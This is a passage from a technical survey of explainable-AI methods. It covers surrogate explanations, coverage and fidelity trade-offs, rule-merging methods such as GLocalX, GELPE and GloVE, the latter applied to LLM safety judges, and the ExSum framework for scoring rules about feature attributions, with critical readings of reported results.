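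In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a three-way trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. For example, the linear formula that best fits the sentiment scorer on all four texts is 0.675 + 0.05 × good − 0.45 × not, and its error is 0.175 on each. Each of the two formulas above is as simple as this one and has no error on three texts, but is off by 0.70 on the fourth. Using both removes the error on all four texts, but the reader then has two formulas and needs to know when to use each.

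Poyiadzi and colleagues studied the trade-off by varying the size of the region a local model has to cover. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear classifiers to points sampled from circles of different sizes around one input. Accuracy generally fell as the circle grew. One feature had a negative coefficient in the smaller circles and a positive one in the largest, so the size of the region can determine whether a feature appears to count for or against an outcome. The researchers recommend looking at explanations for a range of sizes instead of choosing one in advance.

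The selection methods handle the trade-off differently, and they also disagree about what coverage means:

| Method | What counts as covered | Fixed in advance | Maximized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular pick | A feature that appears in a chosen explanation | Number of explanations | Total importance of covered features |
| A single anchor | An input that satisfies the rule | Minimum precision | Share of inputs covered |
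| Integer program | An input within the radius of a chosen local model | Number of local models, radii and minimum fidelity | Number of inputs covered |
| ExplainReduce, coverage version | An input on which a chosen local model has a small enough error | Number of local models and error tolerance | Share of inputs covered |

A coverage of 50% is therefore not comparable between methods. In the integer program, an input can count as covered even if the local model gets it wrong, as long as that model is right often enough elsewhere. In ExplainReduce, an input counts as covered only if some chosen local model is accurate on that input.

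### What a covering set leaves untested

People read a selection of explanations to draw a general conclusion about the model, but none of these scores measures whether that conclusion is true. Someone who sees the greedy selection from the worked example, "not good" and "not dull", might well conclude that "good" lowers the score. The selection has 92% of the best possible coverage, yet the conclusion is false for two of the three texts that contain "good".

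The problem remains even when the explanations are perfectly accurate. Both formulas for the sentiment scorer are exact for the text "good", but one gives the word a positive coefficient and the other a negative one, and the reader still has to infer the general rule.

Anchors are closer to tested general claims because each is a rule with a measured precision, but readers may infer more than the rule contains. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from their anchors that a model of reoffending would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions, because race and gender featured prominently. One anchor predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Its precision means that the model nearly always predicts rearrest for people in this group. Whether race makes a large difference depends on what the model predicts for white men with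 similar records. The search would normally drop an unneeded condition to increase coverage, so race probably helped the rule reach 95% precision. But without that condition, precision might have been 94% or 50%, and the anchor does not show which. To settle the question, researchers would need to state the claim about race explicitly and check it on people the anchor does not cover.

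## Merging local rules into one global rule set

An anchor makes no prediction for inputs that don't meet its conditions, and even ten well-chosen anchors can leave half the inputs uncovered. Several methods merge local rules into one rule set that makes a prediction for every input. Researchers can then run the rule set and the model on the same new inputs and compare their outputs.

### Fidelity and performance degradation

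Since these rule sets output categories, their fidelity is the share of inputs on which they agree with the model. A second score compares their accuracy with the model's:

performance degradation = the model's accuracy − the rule set's accuracy

Accuracy here means the share of outputs that match the true labels. Performance degradation matters to someone who wants to replace the model with the rules, while fidelity matters to someone who wants to learn about the model. A rule set can be as accurate as the model and still have low fidelity. Suppose each classifies 80 of 100 emails correctly as spam or not spam, but they make their mistakes on different emails. The performance degradation is zero, but the model and the rule set disagree on 40 emails, so the fidelity is 60%.

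A rule set can also have perfect fidelity and still leave out much of how the model works. If a score below 0.5 again counts as unfavourable, the rule "unfavourable if the text contains 'not', otherwise favourable" always gives the same verdict as the sentiment scorer on texts made up of "good" and "not", but it doesn't mention "good", even though that word always affects the score.

### GLocalX

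Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start from one local rule per input. They obtained these rules with LORE, which generates artificial inputs close to the one in question, fits a decision tree to the model's outputs for them, and extracts a rule from the tree. GLocalX then merges the rules step by step, starting with the most similar. It measures similarity by coverage, which here refers to inputs:

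similarity = inputs that both rules cover / inputs that at least one of them covers

If two rules give the same output, GLocalX joins them into a broader rule. The new rule keeps only the features that appear in both rules, and for each one it allows any value that either rule allows. For example, "refuse if the applicant is at least 50 and a clerk" and "refuse if the applicant is at least 40 and the loan is over €5,000" become "refuse if the applicant is at least 40". The new rule also covers a 45-year-old manager asking for €1,000, whom neither original rule covered. *CFIRE* (2025), a later method for tabular data, avoids this problem by keeping its rules within the observed regions.

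If two rules give different outputs for the same input, GLocalX keeps the more faithful one and narrows the other. Suppose the more faithful rule is "refuse if the applicant is at least 25 and the loan is at least €10,000", and the other is "accept if the applicant is at least 20 and the loan is over €8,000". GLocalX subtracts the first rule's ranges from the second's one feature at a time, so the second rule now accepts only applicants aged 20 to 25 who ask for €8,000 to €10,000. This removes more than the overlap. Only the second rule covered a 30-year-old asking for €9,000, and now neither does.

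GLocalX keeps a merge only if it does not worsen the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fidelity and penalizes long rules. When no remaining merge passes this test, it stops merging and keeps only the most faithful rules for each output. To make a prediction, it uses the most accurate rule that covers the input, or a default output if no rule does.

Setzu and colleagues tested the method on eight combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the results for a random forest that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The last three methods learn from the forest's outputs without using local explanations.

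| Method | Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All local rules, unmerged | 1,515 | 0.66 |
| GLocalX | 6 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree limited to four levels | 30 | 0.89 |
| CPAR, a rule learner | 53 | 0.91 |
| Full decision tree | 452 | 0.91 |

Merging helped, since six merged rules matched the forest far more often than the 1,515 original ones. But the results do not show that starting from local explanations is better than fitting a small tree to the model's outputs. The four-level tree had higher fidelity in four of the eight combinations, and GLocalX had higher fidelity in the other four. GLocalX always had fewer rules, but Setzu and colleagues had limited it to fewer rules than the smallest competitor had.

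They also print a set of six rules for the same forest, with a fidelity of 0.86. One of these rules predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend, the opposite of what most people would expect. The forest may make the same prediction for these men, or the rule may account for some of the 14% of cases where the rules and the forest disagree. The overall fidelity does not show which is true. None of the six rules mentions race, so someone who read only their conditions would not see that 70% of the people covered by the rules that predict reoffending were African-American, compared with 50% for the other rules.

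### GELPE: a decision tree over important words

Text has no ready-made features like age or loan size, so GELPE uses attributions to choose a vocabulary. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *From large language models to small logic programs* and tested it on versions of BERT, an early language model, that they had trained to classify texts.

GELPE first runs an attribution method such as LIME on many texts and averages each word's attributions for each class. The words with the highest averages become yes-or-no features, as do pairs of these words that occur close together. GELPE then fits a decision tree to BERT's outputs, using only these features. Each path through the tree becomes a rule in an ordered list, where a rule applies only if no earlier one did. The attributions determine which words the tree can use, but the tree learns their effects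 from BERT's outputs. It can therefore represent conditions such as "good" without "not", which average attributions cannot express.

The results depended on the task. For spam comments on YouTube, 57 rules averaging nine conditions each reached 94% fidelity. A smaller set of 32 rules, averaging about seven conditions each, reached 88%. Some of these rules identified spam by words like "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe". For a model that identifies moral values in tweets about the 2016 US election, the best fidelity was 77%, which took 369 rules averaging 18 conditions each. Few people could learn much from a list that long. For tweets about Hurricane Sandy, fidelity never exceeded 63%.

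High fidelity can also be easy to reach. For spam text messages, fidelity ranged from 86% to 92%, but a single rule that called every message legitimate would have scored about 87%, because about 87% of the messages in that collection are legitimate and BERT classified nearly all of them correctly.

Fidelity also depended heavily on the attribution method. With 50 words per class, fidelity on the YouTube comments was 88% when the words were chosen using LIME and 43% when they were chosen using SHAP. Agiollo and colleagues compared seven attribution methods and found that most identified different words as important.

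### CLoVE and GloVE: rules made of concepts

Individual words are often a poor basis for rules about meaning, since "cut off" can occur in a threat or a recipe. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) instead build rules from short phrases that they call concepts. They use these rules to explain language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. One part of their method, CLoVE, produces a local rule for each prompt, and the other, GloVE, merges these rules.

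In their main example, a judge wrongly labels as harmful a question about how to cut off the heads of some fish for cooking. CLoVE explains this verdict in four steps:

1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and condenses its arguments into concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each verdict. Here these are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
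3. A language model acting as verifier discards any concept that these words do not support.
4. CLoVE combines the remaining concepts into a rule: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.

The DESPITE part can show how to improve the judge's instructions, for example by making an exception for cooking. However, the concepts come from a different model, and only the LIME words connect them to the judge. Gajcin and colleagues describe the verified concepts as sufficient to flip the verdict, but the verifier only compares concepts with words, without removing a concept from the prompt and running the judge again.

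*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct check for models that classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts in a payment system. It selects representative nodes, and a language model writes a rule for each one as a short program. It then runs each program on other nodes, compares the results with the classifier's predictions, and has the language model revise the rule until it is accurate enough or the limit on attempts is reached. The rules for each class are combined into a global explanation, in which a node belongs to the class if any of the rules applies.

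GloVE starts by turning the local rules into a graph. Each concept is a node, and links connect the BECAUSE concepts of a rule to its DESPITE concepts. GloVE then simplifies the graph over several rounds:

1. It finds a cluster of similar concepts that support the same verdict.
2. A language model proposes several labels for the cluster.
3. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each label. For example, "cutting off heads" entails "violence", but not the reverse.
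4. GloVE chooses the label that the most concepts entail with high probability. It replaces those concepts with the label, which inherits all their links.

Finally, GloVE turns each remaining concept into a rule, such as "harmful IF violence DESPITE culinary context, video game context". Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves every link from the local rules. But it can create combinations that no local rule contained. Suppose "cutting off heads" was linked only to "culinary context", and "making a weapon" only to "video game context". If both become "violence", a question about beheading a video game character also counts as harmful under the new rule, even if the judge would allow it.

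### How well the merged rules match the judges

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, with seven datasets of prompts and other texts. They compared GloVE with GELPE. The table shows fidelity.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
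| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE had higher fidelity than GELPE on six datasets and tied with it on the seventh. For LlamaGuard, GELPE had higher fidelity on five datasets, mostly by a small margin, and GloVE on one.

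The highest fidelity scores are the least informative because they come from SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of harmful requests. A competent judge labels nearly all of them harmful, so a single rule that labels every request harmful would have high fidelity. GELPE's fidelity for Granite Guardian was 0.22, far below what that rule would score, so GELPE is an easy baseline to beat. Datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts are a better test, and on one of them, XSTest, GloVE's fidelity was only 0.74 and 0.60 for the two judges. Its performance degradation there was zero for both, so performance degradation can't replace fidelity as a measure.

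Gajcin and colleagues also report an F1 score for agreement with the judge. It combines precision, the share of texts the rules label "harmful" that the judge also labels "harmful", and recall, the share of texts the judge labels "harmful" that the rules also label "harmful". On OpenAIMod with LlamaGuard as the judge, GELPE had higher fidelity than GloVE but a much lower F1 score (0.28 compared with 0.67). This suggests that GELPE's rules agreed with LlamaGuard mainly about harmless texts.

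To test whether the entailment check matters, the researchers ran the method again without FactReasoner. For Granite Guardian, fidelity fell on six datasets, including from 0.88 to 0.05 on AgentHarm and from 0.99 to zero on SimpleSafetyTests, but rose from 0.93 to 1.0 on HarmBench. For LlamaGuard, it fell from 0.77 to 0.32 on SafeRLHF and from 0.75 to 0.57 on BeaverTails, barely changed on three datasets, and rose on OpenAIMod and XSTest. The rise on OpenAIMod, from 0.56 to 0.73, is misleading because the unchecked rules did not reproduce a single "harmful" verdict, so the F1 score fell to zero. The check seems to prevent some badly wrong labels, but it does not reliably improve every rule set. Small differences mean little, since the complete method's scores differ by up to 0.09 between this experiment and the main one.

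Another experiment altered the prompts, for example by adding unrelated text before and after them. On OpenAIMod, this reduced Granite Guardian's accuracy by 0.29 but raised that of the GloVE rules by 0.04. Gajcin and colleagues count this robustness as a strength, and it is one if the rules are meant to replace the judge. But the rules failed here as an explanation of the judge. If the two were about equally accurate beforehand, as in the main experiment, they must have disagreed on at least roughly a third of the altered prompts.

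### A user study with 18 participants

Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the rules help people predict a judge's decisions. They recruited 18 coworkers and gave one group GloVE rules and the other GELPE rules. Each person saw ten prompts from XSTest and predicted whether the judge would call them harmful. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which was not a significant difference. The GloVE group gave higher ratings on every measure of satisfaction, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04). One such result can easily occur by chance when a study compares several ratings.

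The data do not support the paper's claim of a marginal improvement in understanding. If the groups were the same size, each made 90 predictions, so the difference is about two correct answers. Even if all the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 points in GELPE's favour to 16 points in GloVE's. The study therefore could have missed a substantial advantage for either method. Random guessing would be right half the time. The study also had no group without rules, so it cannot show whether either kind of rule helped.

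Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the GloVE rules and attribute this to a trade-off between faithful and understandable explanations. The wording of the rules may also have confused participants. GloVE applies "harmful IF violence DESPITE culinary context" only when both concepts are present, but most people would take it to cover all violent prompts, even those about cooking. Readers also have to judge whether a concept such as "distressing imagery" is present, whereas anyone can check whether a prompt contains the words in a GELPE rule.

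The rules also limited how accurate participants could be. On XSTest, the rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of prompts and LlamaGuard on 60%, so even someone who applied them perfectly would often have been wrong about the judge. Comparing participants' answers with the rules' own predictions would show how much of the error came from misunderstanding the rules and how much from the rules being wrong.

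### Asking questions about a large rule set

A rule set that is too long to read can still be useful if people can search it. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores local explanations of an image classifier in a database and lets users ask about them in ordinary language. Each explanation lists a minimal combination of objects that is enough for the classifier to recognize a scene, such as a bedroom. A language model translates the user's question into a database query based on 24 templates, and a second model puts the result into words.

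For example, a user can ask which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms. GLARE reports that walls appear 80% of the time and sofas 60%, and shows three of the images with the important objects highlighted. The wording makes this sound like a fact about living rooms, but the percentages come from explanations of the classifier.

On familiar types of question, the main version of GLARE retrieved the right result 95.2% of the time. On a second image collection with different objects and scenes, it was right about 90% of the time. It was right only 35% of the time on questions with unfamiliar wording or structure, and only 12% on informally worded ones. Users may not notice these errors, because 99.3% of the queries for unfamiliar questions still ran. When no template fits, GLARE tends to use the closest one, so the user gets a plausible answer to a different question. An error message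 would be safer for someone trying to find out how a classifier works, though Vasu and Mangannavar call this behavior graceful degradation.

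## Testing general claims drawn from explanations: coverage, validity and sharpness

A merged rule set describes a model's outputs, but people who read attributions usually draw claims about the attributions themselves, such as the claim that positive words count strongly towards a favourable verdict. Fidelity does not test these claims. ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns them into precise rules and scores the rules on a whole dataset.

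Zhou (2023), in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, defends the focus on attributions. Some model behaviors are easy to state as patterns in attributions but hard to state as rules about outputs. ExSum also works with any model and any attribution method, whereas Zhou considered output rules almost impossible to learn for text. GELPE and GloVE have since weakened the argument about text. Because ExSum's rules describe attributions, any faults in the attributions carry over to the rules.

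### How people generalize from explanations

The argument for ExSum starts from the fact that people judge a classifier's accuracy by counting its correct labels on a test set. Suppose a classifier correctly labels as favourable a sentence from a film review that calls the plot shaky but the script "still memorable for some great one-liners". This one success wouldn't show that it recognizes favourable sentences in general, because a coin toss would get a single sentence right half the time. On a test set, the classifier that Zhou and colleagues studied labelled 887 of 909 favourable sentences correctly, or 97.6%.

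People are less strict with explanations. For the same sentence, SHAP gives "memorable" an attribution of +0.48, "great" +0.37 and "for" −0.02, on a scale where the largest attribution in the test set has a size of 1. From this one sentence, readers may generalize that the model gives highly positive words a large positive weight and ignores stop words (common function words such as "the" and "of"). Before ExSum, there was no standard way to count how often such a generalization holds.

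Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the order in which people reason. An attribution is a mathematical statement about one input, for example that the score falls by a certain amount when "great" is hidden from the model. Readers first turn it into an interpretation, such as "'great' is important", and then generalize the interpretation. They can't check the generalization because "important" hasn't been defined. With ExSum, they instead generalize the mathematical statement, test the generalization, and then interpret it.

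### Rules about attributions

The basic unit in ExSum is one feature in one input, such as "memorable" in the sentence above. The same word in another sentence is a separate unit. A unit u consists of an input, the output and the position of the feature, and e(u) is its attribution. A rule has two parts:

- a(u), the applicability function, is 1 if the rule covers the unit and 0 if it does not.
- b(u), the behaviour function, gives the range in which the rule predicts that e(u) will fall.

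To test the conclusion about positive words, Zhou and colleagues used the sentiment scores that come with the dataset. Their rule covers every word that scores at least as high as "memorable" (0.638). It predicts an attribution between 0.479 and 1, where 0.479 is the attribution of "memorable" before rounding.

Both functions can be more complex. For example, a(u) might select only words in long sentences, or only inputs where the model gives its chosen class a probability of at most 60%. The predicted range can depend on the other attributions in the same input, which allows rules such as "the first word has a higher attribution than any other word."

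One rule describes one habit of the model, so a fuller account needs several, and two of them may cover the same unit. ExSum offers two ways to combine rules:

- In precedence mode, the author ranks the rules, and the highest-ranked rule that covers a unit decides the range. An author who wants to treat positive adjectives separately can put a rule for them above the general rule for positive words.
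- In intersection mode, a unit that both rules cover has to satisfy both, so its range is the overlap. If verbs should fall between −0.4 and 0.4 and strongly positive words between 0.3 and 1, then a strongly positive verb should fall between 0.3 and 0.4.

If the two ranges don't overlap, their intersection is empty, and the combined rule is wrong about that unit whatever its attribution. Zhou and colleagues found no case in their experiments where intersection was preferable. Either kind of combination also has an applicability function and a behaviour function, so an author can combine it with further rules and score the result like a single rule.

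### The three scores

ExSum gives each rule or combination of rules three scores:

coverage = the average of a(u) over all units

validity = the share of covered units for which e(u) lies in b(u)

sharpness = the average over covered units of 1 − P(b(u) without the value e(u))

Here P(range) is the share of all attributions, from both covered and uncovered units, that fall in the range. Coverage refers to features within inputs. Every input has the same total weight, divided equally among its features, so a long sentence counts as much as a short one.

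The four texts from the submodular pick example, "good", "good, funny", "not good" and "not dull", show how the weights work. Occlusion gave "good" a positive attribution in the first two texts and a negative one in the third. The rule that "good" always has a positive attribution covers all of the first text, half of the second and third, and none of the fourth, so its coverage is (1 + ½ + ½ + 0)/4 = 50%. The rule is right for the first two texts and wrong for the third, so its validity is (1 + ½)/(1 + ½ + ½) = 75%.

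Sharpness is high when few attributions overall fall in the predicted range. If someone shuffled the attributions among all the words, the rule would still be right with a probability of about 1 − sharpness, which is the chance level to compare validity with. A rule that covers every word and predicts a value between −1 and 1 has 100% coverage and validity, but normally zero sharpness.

The formula removes the value e(u) from the range because some explainers give many features exactly the same attribution, usually zero. If it kept e(u), a rule that correctly predicted zero would lose sharpness just because zeros are common. When exact values rarely repeat, removing e(u) makes almost no difference.

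### The rule about "memorable"

Zhou and colleagues tried two ranges for words at least as positive as "memorable":

| Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The narrow range comes from the explanation of the example sentence. It is very sharp because only 0.2% of all attributions fall within it, but the rule is wrong for 97% of the words it covers. Highly positive words reach this range more than ten times as often as words in general, so the explanation was not pure accident. But to be right 90% of the time, the rule has to accept any attribution above −0.01, which includes 71.4% of all attributions. This supports only a weaker version of the original conclusion, that highly positive words rarely have a clearly negative attribution.

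The conclusion that the model ignores stop words did not hold up well either. If "ignores" means an attribution between −0.05 and 0.05, the rule has a validity of only 64%, so more than a third of stop words had attributions outside that range.

Scoring a rule can also reveal differences between models that averages hide. The models (a + b)/2 and "exactly one" have identical importance charts, but the rule that feature a has a positive attribution whenever a = 1 is valid 100% of the time for the first and 50% of the time for the second.

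### Reading 1, 10 or 30 explanations

Someone might object that careful people read more than one explanation. To estimate how much this helps, Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who see the SHAP attributions for 1, 10 or 30 sentences, chosen at random or by submodular pick. They turned each reader's conclusions into rules and scored these on 1,910 sentences. The simulated readers followed one of three procedures:

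- **Belief-guided** readers start from what they expect. They assume that words with above-average sentiment have above-average attributions. For stop words, they average the range they expected, −0.05 to 0.05, with the range they see.
- **Quantile-fitting** readers take the attributions they have seen for positive words or stop words and predict the range that contains the middle 90% of them.
- **Word-level** readers write a separate rule for each word they have seen, with a margin of 0.03 on either side of the observed attributions.

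Single explanations gave low validity, and the results varied widely with the sentence chosen. Even with ten sentences, only quantile fitting for stop words with randomly chosen sentences exceeded 80% validity. The belief-guided rules did badly overall because the beliefs were often wrong about this model. Submodular pick shows a wider variety of words, which increased the coverage of the word-level rules, but it generally lowered validity because it under-represented common words.

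The word-level procedure had the highest coverage and validity. But after 30 sentences it had produced more than 500 rules, which still covered less than 60% of the words, and similar words had very different ranges. It also overfitted, because the rules always hold for the sentences they come from but had much lower validity on new ones.

These procedures simulate human readers only crudely. Someone who read ten explanations might draw a more cautious conclusion than "the middle 90% of what I saw", or might notice that a word's effect depends on the words around it. Still, the simulation shows that people normally use samples too small to determine a range of attributions reliably, even for groups of words they have defined in advance.

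### Nine rules for a sentiment classifier

Zhou and colleagues then wrote their own rules for the same classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa with an accuracy of 95.6%. They used 300 sentences to write and tune the rules and kept the other 1,910 for the final test. The rules could refer to any of five features computed for each word: its sentiment score, part of speech, grammatical role, frequency and whether it belonged to a name.

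They built the set one rule at a time. They looked for words that no rule covered yet, wrote a rule for those words, and adjusted its range until its validity was about 90%. The table shows the nine rules.

| Words covered | Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
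| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.10 | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words with no sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |
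| All nine rules, new sentences | | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

The rules generalized well, with a combined validity of 90.7% on the sentences used to write them and 89.4% on new ones. But the researchers chose a validity of about 90% in advance, so sharpness shows how much the rules explain. A combined sharpness of 26.2% means that shuffled attributions would fit the ranges about 74% of the time, so the rules beat chance by about 16 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a crude understanding that misses many subtleties.

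The overall figure hides large differences between rules. The rule for strongly negative adjectives is very informative, with a validity of 92% against a chance level of 17%. The rule for weakly positive words has a similar validity, 91%, but contains almost no information because its chance level is 89%. Stop words, words with no sentiment and weakly positive words make up 80% of the text, and the validity of their rules is only 3 to 14 percentage points above chance.

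Part of this gap follows from arithmetic. If a rule predicts the same range for half of all words and is right about 90% of them, then at least 45% of all attributions fall in that range, so its sharpness can't exceed 55%. A rule about rare words has no such limit. Comparing the sharpness of rules with very different coverage is therefore misleading.

The wide ranges also limit what a reader can learn from the rules about the model's predictions. Based on the average range for stop words, ten of them could together contribute between −0.7 and +1.2. For comparison, "memorable" and "great" together contributed 0.85 in the example sentence.

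### What the sentiment rules uncovered

Writing the rules led the researchers to correct several first impressions. In a few early examples, the names of actors and directors had positive attributions, so the researchers wrote a rule predicting positive attributions for names. When they tuned it on 300 sentences, they found that names have small attributions, which can be positive or negative.

The range for stop words leans towards positive values. When SHAP hides stop words, the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model gives ungrammatical sentences less favourable scores, so SHAP assigns stop words positive values for keeping the sentence grammatical. The model does behave this way, but it may matter little in practice if real reviews rarely lack stop words.

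Negation words such as "not", "no" and "nothing" almost always had negative attributions, whatever the sentiment of the words they modified. One would expect the "not" in "not dull" to count in a film's favour, as it did when occlusion was applied to the hypothetical sentiment scorer. The model may still read such phrases correctly, because SHAP also averages over cases where "dull" is hidden, and "not" without "dull" may well lower the score.

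Zhou and colleagues also found that the rules for negative words were sharper than those for positive words. They inferred that the model treats a negative word as stronger evidence than a positive one. Zewe reports that this may be because reviewers try to be polite when they criticize a film.

The scores support this inference only in part. The ranges for strongly positive words and for strongly negative words other than adjectives mirror each other and have similar validity. Their sharpness differs (40% and 71%) only because 60% of all the model's attributions are above 0.01 and 29% are below −0.01, and predicting a more common value is less sharp. The adjectives are better evidence, since the range for strongly negative ones could stop at −0.06 and still reach 90% validity, and the researchers found nothing comparable for positive adjectives.

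Anyone who uses ExSum to look for bias has to account for the same imbalance. In Zewe's example, a researcher who suspects a model of gender discrimination writes one rule that male pronouns contribute positively and another that female pronouns contribute negatively. If both have high validity, the model is probably biased. But in the review classifier, the rule about male pronouns would have a validity of about 60% even if the model treated them like any other word. Very small attributions would also satisfy the rule, so the researcher would need to set a minimum size.

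The nine rules were better than the simulated readers' conclusions. For strongly positive words and stop words, they combined validity and sharpness better than belief-guided reading or quantile fitting did. The word-level rules combined them about as well, but there were over 500 of these rules and their coverage was lower. The nine rules were based on 300 sentences, while the simulated readers had at most 30, so some of the improvement may come from having more data and not from the framework.

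### Eleven rules for a paraphrase detector

The second experiment used a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same, with an accuracy of 90.7%. This time LIME supplied the attributions, where a positive number counts towards "paraphrase". Zhou and colleagues wrote the rules on 500 question pairs and tested them on about 40,000 others. They soon found that attributions behaved differently depending on the model's verdict, so most groups of words needed two rules:

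| Words covered | Range if the verdict is "not a paraphrase" | Range if the verdict is "paraphrase" |
|---|---|---|
| Words that occur in both questions | Within 0.07 of the matching word's attribution | Within 0.18 of the matching word's attribution |
| Words without a match | −0.35 to 0.01 | No useful range found |
| Question marks at the end | −0.04 to 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Stop words (average) | −0.07 to 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.10 |
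| Negation words | −0.21 to 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.24 |
| All other words | −0.09 to 0.05 on average | −0.13 to 0.25 |

On new pairs, the eleven rules together had a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1%, so they beat chance by about 19 points.

Every range is wider for the verdict "paraphrase", which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the model predicts "not a paraphrase" by default. Many pairs with that verdict are about unrelated subjects, so deleting a word changes little and LIME's attributions stay small and stable. A verdict of "paraphrase" requires all parts of both questions to fit together, so how much each word matters depends on the structure of the questions. This explanation is plausible, but the scores only establish the pattern, and testing the cause would require changing the questions and running the model again.

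The rules for matching words show that a rule can be valid and still leave out something basic. They predict that if "travel" occurs in both questions, its two attributions will be similar, which confirms that the model treats the two questions symmetrically. But the rules can predict one attribution only from the other, and they would be just as valid if matching words counted against a paraphrase. They also show that a rule with a wider range can be almost as sharp as one with a narrower range. The margin is 0.07 for one verdict and 0.18 for the other, but the sharpness is 39.5% and 38.6%.

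As a baseline, the researchers automatically generated rules that predicted a range around each word's average attribution in the 500 pairs. They chose the width of the range to give a sharpness of 29.4%, close to that of their own rules. On the pairs it came from, the baseline did as well as the handwritten rules, with a validity of 90.8%. On new pairs, it covered 82.3% of the words with a validity of 84.4%, so it made a correct prediction for about 69% of all words, compared with 90% for the handwritten rules. It also had more than 2,000 rules. In this task, a word's attribution depends on whether the other question contains a match, which a single average for each word cannot take into account.

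### Perfect scores for a useless explainer

None of the three scores depends on whether the attributions are faithful to the model. Suppose an explainer gives every feature an attribution of zero, whatever the model does. The rule "every attribution is zero" then covers all features and is always right. Its sharpness is also 100%, because the formula removes the correct value, zero, from the range, and there are no other attributions. Even the rule "every attribution lies between −1 and 1" would get perfect sharpness.

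Other uninformative explainers would be harder to spot than the zero explainer. Suppose an explainer looked up each word in a sentiment dictionary and reported the result as the word's attribution, without running the model. A rule that predicted the dictionary value would again score 100% on all three measures, and the explanations would look reasonable. ExSum scores alone are therefore not enough to choose the best explainer.

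The framework's authors accept this and regard understandability as a separate property. Zhou calls it "orthogonal" to correctness and argues that useful explanations need both, and illustrates the difference with two functions for which correct explanations are easy to compute:

- A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of bits. One can work out correctly whether flipping any bit of a particular file would flip any bit of the result. But the answers for one file reveal nothing general, because the function's designers made sure that its outputs follow no usable pattern.
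- The formula y = 10x₁ + 5x₂ + 3 gives x₁ twice the importance of x₂ for every input, so a single correct explanation reveals how the whole function works.

Zhou places neural networks between these two and argues that understandability depends much more on the model than on the explainer. The ExSum experiments do not test this, because they used only one explainer for each model. But attribution methods gave different signs even to "good" in "not good", so the choice of explainer can affect which rules hold.

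Low sharpness is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may respond to words in a complicated way, or the explainer may add noise, as LIME can because it works from random samples. The author of the rules may also have missed a pattern that someone else would find. Applying the same rules to the attributions of a second explainer, or to repeated runs of the first, would help separate these causes.

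### Whether the rules help people

ExSum measures how well a rule fits, but the paper did not test whether reading the rules helps anyone understand or use a model. Zhou agrees that user studies should be the definitive standard for explanations, but gives reasons they are hard to do well. Large studies are expensive (one recruited 3,800 people), and it is unclear whether results from one task carry over to another. People's own ratings of an explanation are also a poor guide to whether it improved their performance.

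Many studies of whether explanations help people had already reported disappointing results. According to Zhou, such studies rarely show why, and the ExSum results suggest that people may have misunderstood the explanations. One could test this by giving some participants only the attributions and others the scored rules as well, then comparing how well each group predicts the model's behavior.

A later study offers indirect evidence. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to judge which of two image classifiers was more likely to be right about a given image. One classifier detected buses and trains, and the other, which had learned from wrong labels, detected cars, vans and trucks. Some participants saw images highlighted by an "oracle", an artificial explainer whose highlighting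 followed a few simple rules and revealed most of the answers.

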